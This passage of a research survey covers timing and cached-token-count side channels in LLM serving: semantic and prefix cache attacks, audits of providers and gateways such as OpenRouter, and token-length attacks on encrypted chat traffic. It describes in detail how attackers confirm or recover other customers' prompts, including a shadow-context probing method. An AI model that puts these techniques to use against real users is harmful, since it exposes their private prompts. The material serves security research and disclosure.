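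An attacker can detect a hit in a semantic cache without precise timing. In tests by Song and colleagues, a stored answer arrived within milliseconds, while a new one could take several seconds. But a hit reveals less than one in a prefix cache, because it shows only that someone asked something similar.

They tested whether an attacker could link a named person to a medical condition. The application used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its default similarity threshold and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model. The simulated victim asked for a meeting agenda about a patient, in varying words, and also sent requests with a different name, a different condition or an unrelated subject. The attacker sent up to five differently worded requests, chosen to cover the likely phrasings without resembling each other too closely, and counted a hit on any of them. Between rounds, about 1,000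 unrelated requests cleared the cache. Each type of request went through 500 tests:

| What the victim had asked about | Attacker reports a match after one request | After five requests |
|---|---|---|
| The right name and condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| The right name, another condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Another name, the right condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Song and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 4.5 percent for one request and 5.6 percent for five. Half of the false samples in that average were unrelated requests, which the attacker almost never mistook for a match. The most serious mistake, attaching the wrong illness to the right person, happened in 15.2 percent of cases with five requests. Suppose one in ten requests about a patient concerns heart disease and the rest concern other conditions. For every 1,000 such requests, the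 attacker would get about 95 correct matches and 137 false ones, so a match would be a reason for suspicion but would be wrong more often than right.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked GPTCache, with a stricter threshold and questions put to a legal advice service. They grouped 200,000 example questions by meaning and tried representative questions from each group. The success rate ranged from 43 percent for questions on infringement to 100 percent for traffic accidents, property disputes and compensation for demolished homes. Each category had only about 30 test questions, which GPT-4 had written, so small differences between categories mean little. Song and colleagues object that the attacker never clears the cache, so it may match its own earlier questions. The attacker did choose new questions that differed from its earlier ones, which should reduce the problem. Zheng and colleagues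 acknowledge that even a correct match doesn't identify the user who asked.

### What the laboratory makes easier

A server under test usually handles less traffic than one in daily use. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured how traffic affected the timing gap between cache hits and misses on a vLLM server in use by real users, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one small Nvidia machine. With only the usual users, Cohen's d, the average gap divided by the spread of the measurements, was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests, and further programs made no clear difference. The single-measurement error rates that Song and colleagues found on their own server would correspond to a d of about 2.5 if the timings followed a normal distribution.

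The fall from 0.78 to 0.21 means an attacker needs roughly 14 times as many measurements. In a later experiment on the same server, a single comparison put a hit and a miss in the right order 70 percent of the time under ordinary use. Abu Bakar calculated that a majority vote over nine comparisons would be right 90 percent of the time. At the worst level of extra load, a single comparison was right 52.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote over nine would be right 56 percent of the time. Both majority-vote figures assume independent errors. The signal was least reliable when the number of competing requests kept changing, because the two requests in a comparison could then meet quite different queues.

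The drop also appeared on a second vLLM installation with two GPUs, where d fell from 3.4 to 0.5. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive, and three of the four prompt-recovery experiments used SGLang. The reply-order attack may also be less affected by load, since delays that affect all of the attacker's requests don't change their order.

That attack also recovers less text on a busy server, because new requests push the victim's text out of the cache before the attacker has finished. Wu and colleagues simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. The attacker recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 users, but recoveries became shorter with more. Two hundred such users together send less than one request a second, which is a low load for a single GPU in commercial use. The limit also depends on the model. Llama 3 8B stores less data per token, so cache entries survive longer,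 and the attacker fully recovered all 153 role prompts tested on it. The researchers measured the cost of the main attacks with only one user on the server.

They also let the attacker know the scheduling policy and guess with the same model that the server ran. Probes can reach a machine that does not hold the victim's text, a problem that Wu and colleagues left for later work. Wang and colleagues argue that this problem is becoming less of an obstacle. Operators increasingly pool the caches of many machines and move old entries to cheaper memory instead of deleting them, which gives an attacker a better chance of reaching an entry and more time to exploit it.

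Software has also changed since 2024. Addagada notes that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer allows one-token blocks, which rules out the token-by-token search there. The timing gap was still present in Addagada's tests of that version and of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, where a hit took about 9 percent of the time of a miss. In the vLLM test, Addagada used the server's counters to confirm that the misses were real. These tests reproduced the timing difference, but Addagada only simulated the recovery of prompts. *From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, still takes its examples of token-by-token recovery from the two older SGLang experiments.

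Attacks on prefix caches also fail if the attacker gets the opening of the prompt wrong. Many applications fetch documents and add them to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and some put private text such as the conversation history first. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, measured the effect using a 300-token document. A correct guess saved 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker also had the right opening, but only 0.06 milliseconds when the opening was wrong, which is too little to detect.

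Newer caching software removes this protection by reusing a stored document wherever it appears in a prompt. The software studied, LMCache running with vLLM, reuses only whole fixed-size chunks and recomputes the tokens left over at the edges. The delay grows with the number of leftover tokens, so it reveals the length of the private text in front of the document. The researchers then recovered the text itself by guessing tokens at the boundary, with as few as 63 requests per token. They succeeded in up to 100 percent of cases when the possible values were limited.

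These attacks fail if each user has a separate cache, but *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separation lengthened the wait for the first token by 8 to 39 percent on a 70-billion-parameter model. It also reports that in one collection of chatbot conversations, reuse was 25 percent between different users and 7 percent within a single user's requests. A company or hospital that runs one server for its own staff therefore has a financial reason to leave sharing on, and in most of these experiments, the attacker is in such a setting.

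## Audits of commercial model providers

The laboratory attacks all depend on a cache that attacker and victim share. Commercial providers don't let outsiders inspect their servers, but anyone with two accounts can look for a shared cache by sending a prompt from one and timing a similar prompt from the other. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed this test into a formal audit and ran it on 17 providers in September and October 2024.

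### Random prompts and pairs of accounts

The auditors played both the victim and the attacker. They attempted a cache hit by sending a random 5,000-token prompt as the victim, then sending a matching prompt as the attacker and timing the response. For a cache miss, they timed the response to a new random prompt. Each test used 250 timings of attempted hits and 250 of misses.

Because the text was random, no other customer could plausibly have sent it, so any hit had to come from the auditors' own earlier request. The text's length made the effect easier to see, since a hit saved about a quarter of a second in the earlier calculation. The auditors could only attempt to produce hits, because they could not be sure that the second prompt would match a stored one.

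Separate tests covered three relationships between victim and attacker: the same user, two users in one organisation, and users in two different organisations. The same-user test also checks the method. If a service doesn't visibly speed up a user's own repeated prompt, a slow response when that user repeats a stranger's prompt is no evidence that the service isolates users from each other.

### The statistical test

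Network delays and other customers' traffic affect every response, so the timings of hits and misses overlap. Gu and colleagues compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible cut-off time t, the test compares the share of attempted hits that had arrived by then with the share of misses, and picks out the largest lead:

D = largest value of (share of hits by time t − share of misses by time t)

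Suppose that after 300 milliseconds, 180 of the 250 attempted hits have arrived but only 90 of the 250 misses. The hits lead by 72 − 36 = 36 percentage points. Some lead would appear even if caching made no difference, because two random samples are never identical. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least this large. With n timings of each kind, it is approximately

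p ≈ e^(−nD²)

A lead of 10 points would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, and one of 36 points about once in 10¹⁴ tests. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if p was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a lead of about 27 points. The test is one-sided. It counts only leads by the hits, because slower responses to repeated prompts would need an explanation other than caching.

A few very slow responses can distort a comparison of average response times. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports a similar audit from late 2025, in which cache hits at Groq, a company that runs open models on its own chips, took longer on average than misses (0.77 seconds versus 0.46). Groq's own data confirmed that the hits were real.

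The strict threshold protects against false accusations. An audit of 17 providers involves many tests, and at the usual threshold of 5 percent, about one in twenty tests would indicate caching where there was none. At 10⁻⁸, even a thousand tests would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false alarm. These probabilities assume that conditions were similar for hits and misses. A server that was busier during the misses could create a lead without any caching, so Fahey alternated the two kinds of request. The strict threshold also means that the audit would usually miss a real but smaller lead, such as 15 points.

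A single timing can be unreliable evidence for an attacker even when the p-value is tiny. At the minimum lead of 27 points, the best cut-off might catch 50 percent of hits but also 23 percent of misses. If hits and misses were equally common, the precision, meaning the share of fast responses that are hits, would be 68 percent. If only one guess in a hundred were right, the precision would fall to about 2 percent. An attacker would then have to repeat the measurement, which brings its own difficulties.

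### Results from autumn 2024

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of the eight, including OpenAI, Fireworks and Deep Infra, all customers shared the cache, so a prompt from one organisation sped up a matching prompt from another. Any customer there could in principle have checked whether someone else had recently submitted a particular long document.

The auditors did not recover any real user's prompt. They already knew the text they were looking for, and their attempts to extract prompts from the live services failed. Their failure is unsurprising because the time saved on one token is about 1/5,000 of the time saved on a 5,000-token prompt. If internet delays have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the earlier formula for repeated measurement requires about 350,000 measurements to confirm one more token, but only one to confirm the whole prompt.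 The audit is therefore good evidence that attackers could confirm a guessed prompt on commercial services in 2024, but not that they could reconstruct one token by token.

The nine providers without a detection may not have been caching, or they may have failed to create a cache entry, sent the probe to a machine without one, or saved too little time for the test to detect. For example, the timing test missed cache hits at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that were revealed by the cached token counts in its responses. DeepSeek had announced in August 2024 that it had turned on caching for all customers. It stores its cache on disks, and reading from a disk may have used up some of the time saved.

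A provider's storage rules can also prevent a cache entry from forming. DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a guide from 2026, describes two requests that start with the same text, A, but end differently. The system stores the first request as a single unit, A plus its ending. The second request doesn't match that whole unit, so it gets no hit, but it causes the system to store A separately. Only a third request that starts with A gets a hit. Long prompts are partly exempt because the system also stores them at fixed intervals. An auditor who tested only one such pair of short prompts would record a miss on a service that does cache.

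The negative result for the eighth provider is stronger evidence because Gu and colleagues detected its cache within an organisation but not between organisations, which shows that their method worked on that service. Even so, an audit covers only the models and dates tested, and a provider can later change its cache settings without telling customers.

### What the timings revealed about an embedding model

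The audit also exposed a design detail that OpenAI had not published. The company sells embedding models, which produce embeddings like those that semantic caches compare. An embedding model can be an encoder, in which every token can draw on the whole text, including later tokens. It can also be a decoder-only model, the type used for chatbots, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

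When two long texts differ only in the last sentence, a decoder-only model can reuse its intermediate results for the identical part. An encoder would have to process the whole text again, because the new ending affects the intermediate results for every token from the second layer on. A faster response to a text with a previously submitted beginning and a new ending therefore points to a decoder-only model. A faster response to an exact repeat would not distinguish between the two designs, because a service could store the finished embedding for either.

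Gu and colleagues found this kind of prefix reuse in OpenAI's embedding model and concluded that the model was probably a decoder-only Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A customer can infer this by timing responses to only their own prompts, so separating customers' caches doesn't prevent it.

### Where providers now separate caches

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers before publishing them in February 2025. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. According to Fahey, providers have since usually separated caches by account or organisation. Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks when customers used them directly.

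By late 2026, most large providers stated a boundary in their documentation. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, DeepSeek, and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

| Provider | Requests can share a cache only within | Response states the number of cached tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation and one processing region | Yes |
| Anthropic | One workspace on its own service; one organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Yes |
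| Google Cloud | One project | Yes |
| Microsoft | One Azure subscription | Yes |
| DeepSeek | One customer | Yes |

Smaller services describe similar limits. Cerebras, a chip maker that also hosts models, reuses stored blocks only within an organisation. Amazon says the cache on Bedrock, its model-hosting service, is specific to the customer's account.

All these boundaries follow contracts and billing accounts. An organisation may be one programmer, a hospital with thousands of staff, or the company behind an app with a million users. Google's projects and Anthropic's workspaces are smaller units, so a company can separate two departments by giving each its own, but doing the same for a million app users is hardly practical.

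Several providers therefore let developers divide the cache further. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes an optional user label that keeps the stored results of a developer's users apart. OpenAI's cache key serves a similar purpose, but Fahey considered it only a hint about which server should handle a request, so two users with different keys could still share stored results. OpenAI's current guide describes the key as separating reuse between groups of requests. For models before GPT-5.6, the guide also recommends using it to steer related requests to the same machine. W&B's *Prefix caching*, the guide for another hosting service, describes a cache salt that also divides the cache.

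These measures are optional, so a developer who does nothing may leave all of an app's users sharing one cache. Google Cloud advises developers who serve several customers through one system to match the cache boundaries to what each end user is allowed to see.

Fireworks, which hosts open models, gives each account a separate cache on its shared servers, partly to prevent timing attacks. A customer who rents a dedicated deployment gets a single cache for all requests by default, even if the deployment serves many separate users. Fireworks calls the resulting timing attack a "minor risk" and offers an isolation key to prevent it. It also argues that sharing preserves privacy because caching doesn't change the model's replies, but this argument doesn't cover side channels. A dedicated deployment is also closer to the laboratory setting than a large public service is, because one group of users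 shares a limited number of machines.

### Token counts instead of a clock

The audit needed hundreds of timings and a statistical test to detect caching, which many services now report with every response. xAI, Deep Infra and Google's separate Gemini service for developers state the number of cached tokens, as do the providers in the table.

A cached-token count has no network noise, so one request can be enough to detect a cache hit. In Fahey's same-account test of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, requests meant to hit the cache took 0.78 seconds on average and misses took 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The counts confirmed that the cache was working. Without them, the finding that OpenAI kept accounts separate would have had little support, because the timings did not detect sharing even within one account.

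A count of cached tokens can also show how far two prompts matched. In an example from Microsoft, 1,408 of a prompt's 1,566 tokens came from the cache. Microsoft's service requires a match of at least 1,024 tokens and then counts in steps of 128, so the match with the stored prompt probably ended between 1,408 tokens and the next step, 1,536. This is more useful than a yes-or-no answer to someone trying to discover another person's text, although they would still need to know more than a thousand tokens of the opening.

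Rounding makes the count less precise on some services. OpenAI rounds the count down to a multiple of 128 for its older models, but for GPT-5.6 and later it reports exactly which permitted boundary the match reached.

OpenAI's count records the tokens that it bills at the cached price. The company guarantees eligibility for that price for a minimum period, but does not guarantee that its servers will reuse the stored results or respond faster, so a response can report a hit even when no time was saved. Adding random delays would not hide such a hit, because the count would still reveal it. Removing the count would deprive customers of information they need to check their charges, and a discount on the bill could still reveal the hit.

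Where the provider keeps organisations' caches separate, the counts can reveal only what someone in the same organisation has sent. An employee with direct access to the company's account could use them to check whether a colleague has submitted a particular document. For an ordinary chatbot app, the provider sends the counts to the developer's software, and the developer usually has no reason to pass them on to users. An app user who wants to probe the cache therefore still has to measure the delay.

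## Audits of gateways that resell model access

Unlike most chatbot apps, a gateway has a reason to show its users cached-token counts, because they are developers who pay for those tokens. OpenRouter, a large gateway, returns the number of tokens read from and written to the cache with each response, according to its prompt caching guide. A gateway's customers may also share a cache that the provider meant for one organisation. Two audits, one from late 2025 and one from summer 2026, tested whether a customer could use these counts or response times to detect what another customer had sent.

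### How a gateway merges its customers

A customer sends each request with a key issued by the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the gateway checks this key, picks one of its own accounts at a model provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. Because the request arrives under the gateway's account, the provider has no direct way to tell the gateway's customers apart. Cache boundaries such as OpenAI's organisations and Google's projects therefore apply to the gateway as a whole, not to each of its customers. Two rival companies would have separate caches as direct customers of OpenAI, but they may share one if they use the same gateway.

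Giving every customer a separate provider account is difficult. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request and that Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. If a gateway spread 1,000 customers evenly over 100 workspaces, two customers picked at random would have only a 0.9 percent chance of sharing a workspace, but each customer would still share one with nine others. Some gateways have far more customers than this example, and OpenRouter reports 10 million users.

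Some resellers have even less room to separate customers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes a market, mostly in China, in which resellers pool keys from many sources, including free trials and stolen credit cards, and sell access at a discount. They mostly run two legitimate open-source gateways, One API and its successor New API. Other gateway software can redistribute access to consumer subscriptions, which have no workspaces or projects for keeping customers apart.

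### Fahey's audit of OpenRouter

Fahey tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between 12 November and 8 December 2025. Requests took three routes: directly to the provider, through OpenRouter using its own provider accounts (the default), and through OpenRouter using provider keys that customers supplied. On each route, the victim and attacker shared an account in one test and had different accounts in another, giving six arrangements per provider.

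Each arrangement had 250 pairs of measurements. Fahey first timed a new random prompt to get a cache miss. The victim then sent a different random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and the attacker sent a probe that matched its first 3,891 tokens. Fahey considered caching detected if the timings passed the strict test from the earlier audit of providers, or if more than half the probes reported over 90 percent of the expected prefix as cached. The table shows which method detected caching:

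| Route | Accounts | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Same | Timing and counts | Timing | Counts |
| Direct | Different | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| OpenRouter's keys | Same | Counts | Timing | Counts |
| OpenRouter's keys | Different | Counts | Timing | Counts, but for only 4.8% of probes |
| Customers' own keys | Same | Counts | Timing and counts | Counts |
| Customers' own keys | Different | Neither | Neither | Neither |

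The two methods often disagreed. When Groq's model ran through OpenRouter's default route, the counts showed a 100 percent hit rate between accounts, but the hits were only about 0.03 seconds faster on average, too weak a difference to pass the timing test (p = 0.0017, against a threshold of 10⁻⁸). When two separate accounts used Groq directly, attempted hits were faster than misses (0.29 seconds against 0.43), but the counts showed no hits and the timing difference was again too weak to pass the test.

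OpenAI's timings revealed no caching on any of the three routes, so the findings for OpenAI depend entirely on the cached-token counts. The Fireworks findings depend almost entirely on timing. Fahey writes that Fireworks doesn't report cached tokens, although the results include one detection by count. The timing test detected Fireworks' cache in all three same-account arrangements, which makes the test's negative results for separate accounts more credible.

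The evidence of sharing is weakest for OpenAI. Twelve of 250 probes hit (4.8 percent), well below Fahey's threshold of one half. Fahey still treats this as a leak because the prompts were random, so even a few genuine hits mean the caches were not fully separate. But an attacker with such a low hit rate would miss most of the prompts they were looking for. Over half the probes hit when both parties used the same OpenRouter account, so something apparently kept the two accounts' requests mostly apart. The requests may usually have gone to different machines, or OpenRouter may have used more than one account at OpenAI.

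Fahey concludes that OpenRouter's shared provider accounts caused the leak, because it disappeared when customers supplied their own keys. Sun and colleagues point out that supplying a key can also change the capacity a request uses, its scheduling and its route. The comparison therefore shows that customers on the default route could detect each other's prompts, but not which step caused the leak. Fahey also warns that attackers might reconstruct the system prompts of other customers' applications. The audit did not test this, and its simulated attacker already knew all 3,891 matching tokens.

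### The four-request test

Sun and colleagues designed KeyPooling to find out where a gateway loses track of its customers' identities. Their basic test needs only four requests and uses cached-token counts instead of timing. Alice and Bob are two customers of a gateway, both controlled by the researchers. P is a long random prompt that nobody has sent before, and P′ is another. The numbers in the table are the cached tokens reported when the researchers ran the test through gateways connected to OpenAI:

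| Request | Shared cache | Separate caches | What the reply rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sends P | 0 | 0 | P was already in the cache |
| Bob sends P | 1,408 | 0 | With a hit: Bob cannot reach Alice's entry |
| Alice repeats P | 1,408 | 1,408 | The service never stored P, or doesn't report hits |
| Bob sends P′ | 0 | 0 | The service reports cached tokens for any prompt |

A zero for Bob is meaningful only if Alice's repeat returns a nonzero value. If her repeat also returns zero, the service may not have stored P at all, and Sun and colleagues classify the test as inconclusive. They do the same if an error, a retry or a change of model makes the replies hard to compare.

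A negative result is still weaker than a positive one. Suppose the cache is shared but Alice's first request fails to create an entry. Bob's first request then misses but may store P, in which case Alice's repeat hits Bob's entry. The four replies would look the same as those from separate caches. A positive result is not ambiguous in this way, because only Alice had sent P before Bob's first request.

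The test relies on honest counts of cached tokens, which reach the customer through the gateway. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 gateways with the official services and found five that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens for identical requests. These were counts of all input tokens, not the cached count used in the test. Customers could not see what the gateways had forwarded, so they could not tell whether the extra tokens were real. The four-request test guards against some distortions of the cached count. A constant surplus would show up in the replies to Alice's first request and to P′, and removing the count would produce four zeros, an inconclusive result. A gateway that altered the count selectively could still mislead the auditor.

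Timing would have been a poor substitute. In 380 earlier observations that Sun and colleagues collected without streaming, response times separated hits from misses with a score of 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. Those data didn't include the time to first token, so they don't show how well a careful timing attack would work.

### Where gateways lose the customer's identity

Sun and colleagues first ran the test on five open-source gateways they had installed themselves: New API, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. They read the code to see how each one chooses a provider key. By default, the gateways choose by model, group, provider or route, and none uses the customer's identity. Three choose a new key for every request. If an operator buys more keys without changing these settings, customers still share keys, and each customer's prompts end up in more caches over time.

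The researchers then set up each gateway with two customers sharing a single provider key. All five gateways let Bob read Alice's entry, both at OpenAI and at Anthropic, where the hits covered 1,066 to 1,074 tokens. A recording program between the gateway and the provider confirmed that all four requests had reached the provider, which rules out a cache in the gateway. The software therefore does nothing on its own to keep customers apart when they share a key, but the results don't show how many operators have set up their gateways this way.

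Exposure also depends on the provider's caching rules. OpenAI caches eligible prompts automatically. In the Anthropic tests, customers had to request caching, so those who never request it are not exposed through that cache. Google's Gemini has both an automatic cache and one that customers create explicitly. No valid test of the automatic cache showed one customer's request reading another customer's cached data. Four of the five gateways rejected requests to create an explicit cache, and the fifth, LiteLLM, forwarded them only after the researchers granted a special permission.

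To find the cause of the sharing, the researchers changed one part of the path at a time. They ran 15 trials in random order at an unnamed provider, without a gateway. When Alice and Bob used the same account and cache namespace, Bob got a cache hit in all five trials. Changing only the namespace reduced this to zero out of five, as did changing only the account. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Giving the two customers separate provider accounts also stopped the sharing on New API and LiteLLM.

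A gateway could keep customers separate on one path but not on another, so an audit of one path is poor evidence about the others. Sub2API, for example, has separate code for different model interfaces. Its general OpenAI code passed on a cache key that both customers had used, and Bob got a cache hit. He got no hit through the code for xAI's Grok models, which created a distinct namespace for each customer. LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the namespace field.

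Some gateways also pass requests to other gateways. In one experiment, the first gateway marked each request with the customer's identity, but the second replaced the mark with its own, and Bob could again read Alice's entry. When the second gateway kept the original mark, he couldn't. The researchers tested each setup only once with a real provider. They then repeated the comparison with five new prompts on a local test server, which confirmed what the gateways forwarded but provided no further evidence about the provider.

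When a gateway uses a pool of keys, exposure is intermittent. With a pool of two keys, Bob got a hit in all three trials where the gateway happened to choose the same key for both customers, and in none of the three where it chose different keys. A miss on one attempt is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will also miss.

### Results on OpenRouter and other live gateways

On one OpenRouter route, Bob read Alice's cache entry in all five trials with OpenRouter's keys and in none with the customers' own keys. This agrees with Fahey's result. The hits on that route cannot be explained by the provider sharing one cache among all its customers, as several providers did in 2024, because such a cache would also have produced hits with separate keys.

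Sun and colleagues then tried to cover the models that people use most. From OpenRouter's daily rankings for 26 July to 1 August 2026, they took all 28 eligible closed chat models among the top 50 by token volume. They fixed this list before they knew any results:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| At least one route with a read between accounts | 12 |
| No read on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
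| Untested | 4 |

The tested models accounted for 80.5 percent of the token volume on the list, and the 12 that tested positive accounted for 33.7 percent, so positive results were common among heavily used models. The retained records cover 156 requests, which reportedly cost 66 cents.

The results don't show that 12 out of 13 models, or a third of the traffic, are exposed. The researchers counted a model as positive if any tested route was positive, even if other tests of that model disagreed. Many of the 11 inconclusive models may have routes that separate customers. OpenRouter can also send requests for one model to several providers or accounts, and the rankings don't show how often it uses each. All the tests used the same pair of accounts, which may have shared a key by chance. The researchers compared OpenRouter's keys with customers' own keys on only one route, so they can't show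 that the gateway caused every positive. When they tested one provider directly, it reported extra cached tokens if two teams used the same conversation identifier.

The researchers also found six suitable gateways run by other operators. Two ran New API. One had positive results for GPT and Grok models, while the other had a negative result in one direction and an inconclusive result in the other. Two gateways based on Sub2API had hits in two of nine and one of eight valid tests, respectively, an irregular pattern that a pool of keys could produce. The last two, whose software the researchers could not identify, leaked in both directions. The researchers selected gateways by availability and found no suitable ones running uni-api, MetaAPI or LiteLLM.

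### Confirming that someone sent a known text

A positive result in the four-request test shows that an attacker can confirm a guess. If Bob has a copy of a company's confidential instructions, a hit reveals that some customer has recently sent them. He can check whether a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine the same way. Bob doesn't learn which customer sent the text, although he may be able to guess if the pool is small.

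An attacker can often meet the minimum prompt length by using a coding agent's public instructions, which the agent places before the user's private text. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public versions of these instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Only two contained details that vary between users or sessions, such as a folder name, and these details came near the end. The parts that an outsider could reproduce ran from 1,559 to 8,794 tokens, above the minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens the researchers had observed. A hit on public instructions alone reveals almost nothing, since many customers send them, but reproducing them brings the attacker to the point where the private text starts.

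### Recovering unknown text

Finding out what comes after that point is much harder. Sun and colleagues managed it once on a live gateway, using a Grok model and a secret they had planted. A simulated victim sent about 960 known words followed by eight secret ones. Each secret word was a single token from a list of four, so there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits of information.

The attacker searched one position at a time, as in the earlier calculation, and all eight choices were correct. The program that made the choices had no access to the answer, which the researchers had fixed before sending any requests.

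The difficult part was making sure that a hit came from the victim's entry, because the attacker's own probes also enter the cache. The attacker therefore used a second, "shadow" context of the same length and structure, with different random words at the beginning. The victim never sent this text, so any cached entries for it came from the attacker. For each candidate word, the attacker sent the shadow version twice, once to store it and once to read the count. Then the attacker sent the real version once and subtracted the shadow count from the real one. At the first position, the counts were:

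| | Wrong word | Right word |
|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens, shadow context (second request) | 1,141 | 1,141 |
| Cached tokens, real context | 1,126 | 1,127 |
| Difference | −15 | −14 |

The difference is negative because the shadow request matched nearly all of the attacker's own earlier text, while the real request could match only up to the end of the victim's entry. One candidate was one token higher than the other three. The attacker accepted a word only if this happened and all the checks on the route, model and prompt length succeeded.

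As a final check, the researchers repeated the procedure without the victim's request. All four candidates then had the same difference, −15, so the extra token in the first run must have come from the victim's text. The attack and the repeat took 128 requests each and the victim's part took two, for a total of 258 in about 54 seconds. An attacker willing to accept more uncertainty could skip the repeat.

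The team's own records show why these checks matter. An older version of the method produced three apparent successes, each for a single position. The researchers withdrew all three after a later review because they could not rule out the attacker's own cache entries as the cause in any of the comparable runs.

Later attempts with eight candidate words per position failed. In two runs, the right word stood out at all seven positions tested, but in each run the reply for one wrong word showed too few cached tokens. The entry might have expired, or the request might have taken a different route. The procedure stopped because the attacker could not compare all eight candidates without a usable count for that word. Another run, designed to tolerate missing replies, failed a route check before testing any words. In a diagnostic test where the researchers supplied the correct earlier words, a forced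 choice was right at only three of six positions.

On a different gateway, Bob could detect Alice's known text in both directions but could not get a clear signal for even the first unknown word. Repeated probes had created entries in both the real and the shadow contexts. A route that lets an attacker confirm known text therefore doesn't necessarily let them recover unknown text.

The successful attack also needed a count that changed by a single token. Sun and colleagues checked 11 Grok models on one gateway and found that only one consistently reported such small steps. Four did so only some of the time, including the model in the successful attack. Two reported in blocks of 128 tokens, and the other four gave irregular or incomplete results.

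To recover real text, an attacker would also have to find the right candidates, a problem the four-word list avoided. The researchers studied this separately with 76 public chatbot conversations and simulated, error-free feedback. With 3,000 probes, the attacker recovered the text up to the ninth token in 18.9 percent of cases, or in 64.5 percent if the first token was known. Up to the 17th token, the rates were 11.4 and 51.3 percent. These rates apply to a gateway that always gives a clear answer, which the live gateways did not. Sun and colleagues found no stable live setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

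Their eight-word result is good evidence that recovery through a commercial gateway is possible under favourable conditions. But it was a single success on a route that the researchers had first searched for and calibrated, so we can't infer from it how often an attacker would succeed. Both audits used only the researchers' own accounts and artificial text, so they aren't evidence that anyone has stolen a real customer's prompt, and we can't use them to estimate how many customers are exposed.

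### How the gateways responded

Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the private code repository. Fahey sent an invitation but received no further response. Sun and colleagues use code names for the other live gateways because they are still disclosing their findings to the operators, and they report no replies.

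According to its current guide to prompt caching, OpenRouter tries to send each conversation back to the same provider, which makes cache hits more likely. For one provider, Z.AI, it also sends a key derived from the customer's account to keep a session's requests on the same cache. The key may reduce sharing between customers, but the guide presents it as a way to get more hits and doesn't include a guarantee that customers are kept apart in the providers' caches.

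OpenRouter already gives some providers a way to distinguish its customers. *User Tracking* states that OpenRouter sends a hashed user identity to providers that require one. The stated purpose is to prevent a provider from blocking a whole account because of one user's abuse, and the page doesn't mention caches. OpenRouter applies a much stricter rule to its own cache, which stores complete responses. *Response Caching* states that only the API key that created an entry can use it, even within the same organisation.

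OpenRouter's zero-data-retention setting does not prevent probing of the providers' caches. OpenRouter still sends requests made with this setting to providers that cache prompts automatically, because it doesn't consider in-memory caching to be data retention. Clark (2025), in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, defends this policy on OpenRouter's behalf, arguing that providers store only temporary keys and values, from which a prompt would be difficult to reconstruct. But an attacker doesn't need the stored data to probe a cache, because he can send the same text and read the count of cached tokens.

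## Reading encrypted chat traffic from its timing and size

Researchers have used the size and timing of encrypted packets between a user and the service to infer the topic of a conversation, the language of a reply and sometimes much of its wording. A network observer can record these packets without an account at the provider or access to a shared cache, so giving every customer a separate cache doesn't prevent the attack.

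### What encryption leaves visible

Chat services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary websites. TLS makes the text unreadable but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

encrypted size = original size + C

where C is a small constant. TLS doesn't hide timing either, so a streamed reply of 200 tokens can give the observer 200 sizes and 199 gaps instead of one size and one delay.

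Message sizes can reveal the length of each token. A service wraps every token in fixed text, such as field names, before sending it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that this text takes up 102 bytes in DeepSeek's chatbot, so a 107-byte message contains a token of five characters. DeepSeek's API, the interface for developers, sends one to three tokens at a time and adds about 264 bytes for each. An 804-byte message therefore contains three tokens totalling about 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264).

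### From token lengths to sentences

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reconstructed text from such lengths. Lengths alone are not enough to identify a sentence, because too many sentences fit them. For example, if "She has a ___ and a ___" is missing a four-letter noun and then a five-letter noun, at least 880 nouns fit the first gap and 905 fit the second, which makes nearly 800,000 possible sentences.

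The researchers trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into English. They gave it each guessed sentence as context for the next, since the sentence after one about applying a cream is probably also about the cream. They also trained it on sample replies from the assistant under attack, because chatbots have recognisable styles and repeat stock phrases. The attack reconstructed 27 percent of replies and identified the topic of 53 percent. It recovers only the assistant's replies, but these often repeat the user's question or make it obvious.

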